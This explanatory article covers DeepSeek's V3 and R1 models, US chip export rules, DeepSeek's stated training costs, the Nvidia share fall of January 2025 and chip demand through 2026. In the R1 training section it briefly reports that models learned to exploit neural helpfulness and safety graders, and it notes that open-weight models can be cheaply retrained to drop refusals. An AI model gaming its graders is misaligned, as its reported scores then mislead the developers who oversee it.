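# The DeepSeek shock and the US–China AI race, 2025–2026

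## Chips, models and rivalry before January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It performed nearly as well as the best American models of the day, and anyone could download it. A week later US technology shares fell sharply. American politicians and executives have since argued about which chips Chinese companies may buy, and about whether American developers can take on safety rules with a Chinese rival so close behind. Both arguments began before R1 and depend on technical facts about how companies make AI models.

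### Open weights and compute

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts those numbers until the predictions are good. A developer can keep the finished weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or publish them, as Meta did with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, though its training data and code may stay private. People often call such models "open source", a somewhat loose term, since the weights alone are not enough to rebuild the model from scratch. Anyone with the weights can modify the model, and modest hardware is enough to retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot recall published copies. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another.

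Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ operations. The H100, the chip at the centre of the American AI boom of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A single H100 running at full speed would take about ten years to train GPT-3. Real training runs often reach less than half of peak speed, and a thousand H100s at 40% of peak would take about nine days.

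Nearly all of that work is multiplying and adding big grids of numbers, which graphics chips (GPUs) do well because they carry out thousands of such steps at once. The chips also need fast memory and fast links to each other, because the thousands of chips in a training run constantly exchange partial results. Very few products do all of this well. Nvidia, the Californian company that designs the H100, dominates the market, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes its best chips. China's main alternative at the end of 2023 was Huawei's Ascend 910B, which Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, placed between the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, in performance. A government can try to ration chips because they come from a handful of factories, whereas code and research papers cross borders in seconds.

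### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

Export controls are government rules that require a licence to send listed goods or technology to listed countries or buyers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October of that year. It cited China's military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance as the reasons. Exporters needed a licence to send the listed chips to China, and BIS would presume against granting one. The rule also covered the machines that make advanced chips, and some chips made with American technology abroad, including in Taiwan.

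A chip fell under the 2022 rule only if it passed two tests together. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. BIS gave that measure its present name, total processing performance or TPP, in the follow-up rule a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is:

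TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Manufacturers' datasheets usually count this way already, so in practice the calculation is the advertised trillions of operations per second times the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

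The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, which a footnote in the datasheet from Nvidia (2024) gives as half the advertised figure, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives 15,832. The 16-bit calculation gives the same result because the speed is half as high and the bit length is twice as long. The White House seems to have used similar arithmetic in January 2025 for the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers for access to AI chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the White House equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, or about 15,800 each.

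The H100 had more than three times the TPP limit and links running at 900 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could not sell it in China without a licence. But a chip needed a licence only if it reached both the TPP and link-speed limits. In 2023 Nvidia introduced the H800, an H100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second. It kept the full TPP of 15,800 and was legal to sell in China. Nvidia had already made the same change to the A100, and Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* gives the resulting chip, the A800, a link speed of 400 gigabytes a second too. Slower links hurt training runs that span thousands of chips, but engineers can work around some of the loss, as DeepSeek later did.

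BIS concluded within a year that chips outside the 2022 limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test, which Nvidia had designed its China chips around, as noted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence regardless of link speed, which ended sales of the H800 to China.

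BIS also had to account for buyers who might make up for weaker chips by ordering more of them. Lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 for all chips would have caught gaming cards and discontinued products as well. BIS instead added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuitry in square millimetres and is a rough index of how modern a design is. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more needed a full licence if its density was at least 5.92. Below that density, the exporter had to notify BIS 25 days before shipping a chip to China if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

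Nvidia then designed the H20 around those numbers. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists it at 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, 32 below the 2,400 line. Its density is 2.9, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), against 19.4 for the H100, so it is also under the 3.2 line. The H20 therefore fell below even the middle band, and under these limits Nvidia could ship it to China without notifying anyone.

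| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Free to sell | Free to sell |

On paper the H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power, and it is a much worse chip for training. Running a finished model, called inference, can depend more on memory speed. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and when it serves only a few users at a time, it spends much of its time waiting for the weights. Neither rule limited memory speed. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, about 20% more than the H100's 3.35, and Patel and colleagues put its advantage in running language models at just over 20%. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*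 gives a similar figure but ties it to small batches of requests. The H20 is therefore faster than the H100 at only one kind of work, which became more important once models such as R1 began to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

The H200, another Nvidia chip that comes up often in the later disputes, has the same logic circuitry as the H100 with more and better memory, so its TPP is about the same. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes both chips as exceeding the export thresholds almost tenfold, but that is true only of the 1,600 threshold. Their TPP is a little over three times the 4,800 threshold. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's.

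The 2023 rule also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they bought the chips. But it left a large gap, because Chinese companies could still rent time on H100s from cloud providers, including American ones. CSET expected this to be among the next things BIS would address.

### The race narrative

The chip rules came out of a view, forming in Washington for years, that the United States and China are in an AI contest that one side will win. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American officials have cited the 2030 goal ever since, including in BIS's 2022 rule.

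Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as chair. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It thought China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends held. It wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

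Eighteen months later, a fixed margin no longer seemed enough. In a speech in September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The older policy had let China advance as long as America did too, but the new one gave Washington a reason to hold China back.

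In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. It recommended first that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as good as people across all cognitive tasks. It proposed multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for the work.

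This case is weakest in its picture of China. A plan to lead an industry by 2030 falls short of a state crash programme to build general intelligence, and there was little public evidence of such a programme. Chinese officials, at least when speaking abroad, also described competition as a hazard. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) cites Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who at Davos in January 2025 compared safety measures to the brakes on a car and called disorderly competition over AI a "gray rhino", a probable event with a high impact. Diplomatic speeches may not reflect actual policy, but these remarks give little support to the claim that Beijing had already decided to race.

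### Safety policy at the end of 2024

The United States had no federal law on the safety of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available. It relied instead on an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times the compute of GPT-3, to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute alongside the order, and developers voluntarily gave the institute access to their models. A new president could undo all of this, and Donald Trump won the November 2024 election on a Republican platform that promised to repeal the order.

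California nearly enacted firmer rules with SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down, and they could have been taken to court if their negligence led to a catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

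The two governments had more contact than talk of a race would suggest. On 1 November 2023 China, which already required developers to register public chatbots with the state, joined the United States, Britain and more than 20 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and made a non-binding agreement to work together on the risks. In 2024 each country co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI that May, and in November Biden and Xi Jinping met and agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. According to Concordia AI, Chinese officials said after the meeting that they wanted to keep talking with the incoming US government.

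## How DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, and what it cost

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024. It made R1 by training a copy of V3 to reason. Training V3 took about two months on 2,048 H800s, the export version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The further training for R1 took less than two weeks on 512 H800s.

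### How V3 saved compute

A model like V3 is a stack of layers, 61 in this case. In each layer, an attention step draws in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters, and a conventional "dense" model uses all of them on every token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In all but the first three layers, DeepSeek replaced the single feed-forward network with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One expert runs on every token. For each token, a routing function scores the other 256 and picks the top eight, whose outputs are added together, weighted by score. As a result, V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token.

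Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from July 2024, shows how much computation a mixture of experts can save. It uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, 11 times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. Its training also took about 11 times as many GPU hours, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out when V3 appeared. The mixture of experts seems to account for roughly the whole difference. It doesn't save memory, though, because any expert may be needed for the next token. At 8 bits per parameter, V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than a server with eight H800s can hold in GPU memory.

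Routers tend to send too much work to a few experts, which leaves the chips holding the others idle. The usual remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which somewhat reduces accuracy. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bonus that affects only whether the router chooses it. The bonus rises when the expert gets too little work and falls when it gets too much.

V3 also needs much less memory for attention than a standard design. While a model writes, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token so that it does not have to recompute them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. V3 runs 128 attention calculations side by side in each layer, and each uses a key and a value of 128 numbers each. A standard design would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576, which is 57 times fewer: a 512-number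 summary from which it can rebuild the keys and values, and 64 numbers that track position. This helps mostly when the model is generating text, which V3 had to do a great deal of during R1's training.

DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, when 16-bit was the norm. An H800 runs twice as fast at 8 bits, and the numbers take up half the space. But an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, which makes rounding errors larger. If a whole grid of numbers shares one scale, a single very large entry can cause the others to be rounded to almost zero. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own block. It added up the results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at 16 or 32 bits. In tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit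 run.

The H800's weakness was its links to other chips, which a mixture-of-experts model uses heavily because a token's eight experts may sit on different servers. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and scheduled data transfers to run while the chips were calculating. It set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the transfers. It also saved enough memory to avoid splitting individual matrix multiplications across several chips, the technique that depends most on fast links.

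### How R1 learned to reason

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team used this method to turn the V3 base model into R1-Zero, without first giving the model worked examples of reasoning to imitate. The training questions came from fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program could check answers by comparing a final number with the reference solution or by running code against test cases. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. An answer earned one reward for being correct and another for placing the reasoning between set markers, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the score. The team did not use a neural network as the grader for these tasks because it had found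 that models learn to exploit such a grader's flaws in long training runs.

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question, 16 in R1's case, and scores each against the rest of the group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the model gives four answers to a question and only one is right, the rewards for correctness alone are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation (the square root of the average squared difference from the mean) is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. With three right answers and one wrong, each right answer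 would get +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so an answer with the rarer result has a larger effect. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

Two limits keep the model from changing too fast. The algorithm compares an answer's probability under the updated model with its probability when the model wrote it, and gives no credit for increases beyond a set ratio. That ratio was 11, a loose limit, in the first round of training for R1 itself. The second limit is a small penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model, which the team replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

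The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer. These predictions are poor when the model may revise its reasoning later in the answer, and the extra network takes up a lot of memory. But GRPO's main advantages are lower cost and convenience. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), reports DeepSeek's own comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, in which PPO did much worse than GRPO at its default settings but nearly as well after careful tuning.

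R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the team took the most common answer from repeated attempts. The first version of the paper, in January 2025, reported 71.0% for single attempts. The model's answers grew longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Part of the improvement came at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens and accuracy jumped.

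It is harder to say how much of this ability was new. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, with many examples of step-by-step reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could pick out good solutions from those the base model was already able to produce. They conclude that the base model had the potential and needed hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute to bring it out. The recipe seems to work outside DeepSeek. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, cited other labs' attempts to replicate it and said that pure reinforcement learning can clearly produce very high performance.

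R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and general conversation. To make R1, the team went back to the V3 base model and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, made by filtering and rewriting R1-Zero's output. The resulting model scored 59.0% on AIME, lower than R1-Zero. A round of reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language, brought the score back up to 74.0%. The team then had this version write solutions to a large set of problems, kept about 600,000 correct ones, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks and trained the base model again on the whole set. A final round of reinforcement learning used neural graders for helpfulness and safety, but only in its last 400 steps, because the model began to exploit them when trained on them for longer. DeepSeek also trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models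 on the 800,000 examples and released them with R1.

R1's scores were close to those of o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that it set out to match:

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, %) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics, %) | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software, %) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
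| Aider Polyglot (editing code, %) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions, %) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so R1's 0.6-point lead over o1 is less than one problem and too small to be meaningful. The two models were level on mathematics and contest programming, but o1 was better at science questions and editing code, and much better at factual questions. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was difficult to access from mainland China, so test conditions may have differed. Some AIME problems may also have been in V3's training text, which ran to July 2024. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions word for word, but this filter misses paraphrases. A Chinese mathematics olympiad held after that date is a cleaner test.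 R1 scored 78.8% on it, against 67.6% for o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, and 43.2% for V3.

### What the $5.6 million covers

The cost figure that became famous when technology shares fell in January 2025 comes from the V3 paper. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the total hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It didn't publish R1's cost until September 2025, in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, and used the same hourly price.

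| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The V3 rows add up to $5.576 million and the R1 rows to $294,000. The $294,000 reported in headlines as the price of R1 therefore excludes the training of V3, which accounts for 95% of the chip time behind R1.

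The chip hours are plausible. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token its training compute was:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Each H800 chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second over the 2.66 million GPU-hours reported for V3's main run. That is 17% of the chip's peak speed at 8 bits and 35% of its peak at 16 bits. Well-run training jobs of the period often achieved similar efficiency, so DeepSeek would not have needed a hidden cluster to train V3 in the time it reported.

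By the same estimate, V3 used about ten times the compute of GPT-3 and one thirtieth of the 10²⁶ operations at which President Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 1047 would have applied. R1 added about 5% to V3's chip hours, so an American company could have built it without coming under either rule. Both rules used compute as a proxy for capability, but R1 came close to the best public reasoning model with far less compute than the rules' drafters expected.

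The $5.6 million figure, however, greatly understates the cost of developing V3. DeepSeek said in the V3 paper that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs on the model's design and data, a caveat that heise online's *DeepSeek* quotes in full. The figure also excludes salaries. Designs such as V3's 8-bit scheme take many trial runs to get right, and the R1 team tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model before scaling up. Renting the same 2,048 chips for a full year at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 million. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warned within weeks of V3's release against treating the price of the final training run as the price of a frontier model.

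In January 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, with servers worth about $1.6 billion and running costs of $944 million. DeepSeek has not confirmed these numbers, and they cover more than V3, because the chips also served DeepSeek's users, its other research and High-Flyer. In September 2026, American security agencies alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of American models and that this let it understate its costs (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

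The fairest comparison for DeepSeek's $5.6 million is the cost of other models' final training runs. Scientific American puts that cost at tens of millions of dollars for R1's rivals, and Llama used 11 times as many GPU hours as V3. DeepSeek did save a lot on the run itself, but an outsider repeating the project from scratch would have needed many times $5.6 million.

### From R1 to V4.1

DeepSeek (2026) lists no R2 among its releases up to October 2026. Starting with V3.1 in August 2025, the company built reasoning into its general models, and users could turn it on or off. A month later, V3.2-Exp introduced sparse attention, in which a small scoring network selects the relevant earlier tokens and the model attends only to those. Reducing the computation needed for attention had become more pressing because reasoning models produce long answers and agents, which carry out tasks in many steps,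 process very long texts.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule as before, its training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as much as V3 but a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company kept the mixture of experts, with nearly the same balancing method, but dropped the limit on how many servers a token's experts can span and stored most of the experts' parameters at 4 bits. The biggest change was in attention. V3 had shrunk the cache entry for each token, and V4 also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers read only a selection of the merged entries, while others merge many more tokens at a time and read all the merged entries. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs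 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needed.

DeepSeek also used GRPO for V4, but to train separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work. It then distilled these specialists into a single student model. The student writes answers, and training moves its word-by-word probabilities towards those of the specialists. This distillation replaced the mixed final round of reinforcement learning used in R1.

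DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters, on 10 September 2026. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a new layout of 40 layers, split evenly into an encoder and a decoder. The model uses 8 billion active parameters per token to read the user's text and 16 billion to write the answer. It still uses a mixture of experts, now with 384 experts in each layer, six of them active, according to *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026).

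The split reduces the computation needed for reading but does not by itself shrink the cache, as *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) explains. The smaller cache comes from further compression of attention. V4.1-Flash's cache needs a quarter of the fast chip memory that the previous generation's did, and DeepSeek (2026) says in the Chinese version of its announcement that the cache has shrunk 437-fold since its first model. An agent rereads the same files and instructions at every step, so much of its bill is for text already in the cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek charges $0.003 per million tokens for such text at off-peak times, against $0.15 for new text. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put the model ahead of several American flagships, but the early outside tests that Franzen saw supported its price advantage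 more than any clear lead in ability.

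## The market fall of 27 January 2025 and the first political reactions

DeepSeek published V3 and its low training cost on 26 December 2024, with little effect on share prices. R1 followed on Monday 20 January 2025. The next day President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private venture led by OpenAI and the Japanese group SoftBank to build AI data centres, and AI shares rose. Over the weekend of 25–26 January DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, and investors sold shares on Monday 27 January.

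### A record one-day loss

Nvidia had closed at $142.62 on the Friday. Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*, puts Monday's close at $118.42, a fall of 17.0%. Nvidia had about 24.5 billion shares, so the loss in market value was:

($142.62 − $118.42) × 24.5 billion ≈ $593 billion

Published figures for Nvidia's one-day loss in market value range from $589 billion, in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*, to $594 billion, in California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*. The difference seems to come mostly from the closing price used. For example, NBC DFW's price of $118.58 gives a loss of $589 billion. Either figure was a record for any company, well above the previous record of $279 billion, which Nvidia set in September 2024.

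The Nasdaq Composite fell 3.1% and the broader S&P 500 fell 1.5%. The changes below for Nvidia and the four large technology companies come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), and those for Broadcom and Oracle come from NBC DFW. The figures for the two power companies come from *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) and are from mid-afternoon, before the market closed.

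| Company | Main link to AI | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Electricity | More than −25% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | −20% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −17.0% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17% |
| Oracle | Data centres | −14% |
| Alphabet | Models, cloud | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Models, cloud | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Models, cloud | +0.2% |
| Meta | Models | +1.9% |

Companies that sell chips, power or data-centre space lost the most. Meta and Amazon, which buy many chips and would save money if AI needed fewer of them, rose slightly. Investors were apparently reacting more to DeepSeek's costs than to the arrival of a Chinese competitor.

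A later episode supports this reading. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3, which also came close to the best American models but was not dramatically cheaper to use. The Nasdaq 100 fell by about as much as it had in January 2025, but Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6%, while those of Zhipu AI, a Chinese rival of Moonshot, fell 35.1%. Taboga warns that other news, including company earnings and, in 2026, renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, affected prices on both occasions, so neither fall can be attributed to a model release alone.

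### Why the market took a week

Nvidia's share price should have moved in December, or by 21 January at the latest, if markets absorbed public information at once. Taboga attributes the delay to the time it took for adoption figures and outside analyses to circulate. The newsletter Surface Area cites thin press coverage in the first week and herd behaviour among investors. These explanations are compatible, because few fund managers can judge a technical report on mixture-of-experts training, but anyone can see which app tops the App Store. An investor who expects others to panic also has a reason to sell first.

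It is hard to tell from the dates alone whether mainstream attention or selling came first. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) places the peak of attention on 27 January, the same day as the market fall, but it bases that date partly on the fall itself.

### From cheap training to lower profits

Investors sold in response to the claim that DeepSeek had trained V3 for $5.6 million on weakened chips. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that if other companies could do the same, they would need fewer chips, less electricity and fewer large data centres. Nvidia would then earn less than investors had priced into its shares, which had risen 239% in 2023 and another 171% in 2024.

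The premise was partly right, because the saving was real, but the $5.6 million covered only the final training run. Taboga compares that figure with an estimate of $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 30 times as much. Some of the difference reflects accounting, since Llama took only 11 times as many GPU hours. Even an elevenfold cut in GPU hours could seriously reduce chip sales if companies kept building the same models for the same users.

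There was little reason to expect developers to buy fewer chips. A developer that learns to train a model with a tenth of the compute can use the same chips to train a better one. Cheaper models also attract more use. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same argument about AI (Fortune, 2025).

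The paradox is not a law, and whether it applies depends on how strongly use responds to price. Suppose a new method cuts the compute per task by a factor of *k*, and prices fall in line. If the price elasticity of demand is *e*, meaning that a 1% price cut raises use by about *e*%, then use grows by a factor of *k* to the power *e*. Each task needs only 1/*k* as much compute, so:

new total compute = old total compute × *k*^(*e* − 1)

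With a tenfold saving and an elasticity of demand for AI of 0.5, total compute falls by about two thirds. With an elasticity of 1 it stays the same, and with 1.5 it roughly triples. The disagreement on 27 January was therefore largely about whether the elasticity was above or below 1, and nobody had good data on that.

There were some reasons to expect a large rise in demand for computing. Kahn (2025), in Fortune's *DeepSeek*, pointed out that running costs had held back adoption in large organisations, so lower prices could open up many new uses. Nvidia replied that running reasoning models, which produce long answers, takes large numbers of its chips. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor expected the industry to want more compute and recommended buying Nvidia shares. Nvidia and Microsoft had a financial interest in high demand, since Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft rents them out.

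Growing demand for chips would not necessarily raise Nvidia's profits. Kahn noted that Nvidia's lead was smaller in inference than in training, and that AMD, Google and Amazon all had competing chips. Nvidia could lose market share and still sell more if the market grew fast enough.

### Chip demand and share prices since

Taboga estimates that traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, grew about 109-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Traffic to closed models from the four leading American developers grew 39-fold, but their share fell from 64% to 23%. OpenRouter handles only part of the market and has itself become more popular, so these numbers probably exaggerate the overall growth in AI use.

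Nvidia's sales are better evidence. Its revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $115.8 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026. Profit in the later quarter was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

The customers kept spending too. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, which is 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year, about three times the 2024 total.

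The prediction that cheap training would shrink demand for chips was wrong, at least over these 22 months. The evidence doesn't quite support Taboga's description of this as the Jevons paradox in practice, because spending was already rising steeply before R1, and developers also bought chips to train bigger models and run agents. Demand might have grown about as much without DeepSeek's methods.

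Nvidia's shares recovered part of their loss the day after the fall. A year later they were 58% above their post-fall level, and Insurance Journal (2026) described the original fear as "largely a mirage". The shares reached a record of $243.37 in early October 2026, but by early December they were 43% below it, according to *Nvidia-Aktie 43% unter Allzeithoch* (2026). That is about $139, slightly less than their price just before the DeepSeek fall.

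The autumn fall had other causes. Nvidia lost 18.3% of its market value, or about $913 billion, in the five trading days to 10 November, a slower but larger loss than in January 2025. Ehsan links it to high inflation, a report that at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia hardware had reached Chinese companies through one network, and a board investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted the chief executive, Jensen Huang. The shares fell again after Huang resigned on 12 November (ABC News, *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns*, 2026). On 4 December they dropped nearly 8% in a day after a report that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets (Inquisitr, *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide*, 2026).

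That last worry, whether AI companies can earn enough to pay for their chips, has some support in the biggest buyers' accounts. The combined free cash flow of Fitzgerald's four companies, the money left after capital spending, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. Cheap open-weight models could make this worse by holding down the prices that American developers can charge. A weaker version of the January 2025 argument therefore remains plausible: DeepSeek and its successors could hurt chip sales by reducing the customers' income. Nvidia's order book did not yet reflect this, and the company forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter.

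### "Wake-up call" and "Sputnik moment"

Trump responded within hours of the market's close, at a dinner for House Republicans in Miami. He called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries" and said they had to concentrate on "competing to win" (Meyer, 2025). He also called cheaper AI "a positive", since American companies might find the same solution and avoid spending billions. Later accounts mostly left out his positive view of cheaper AI.

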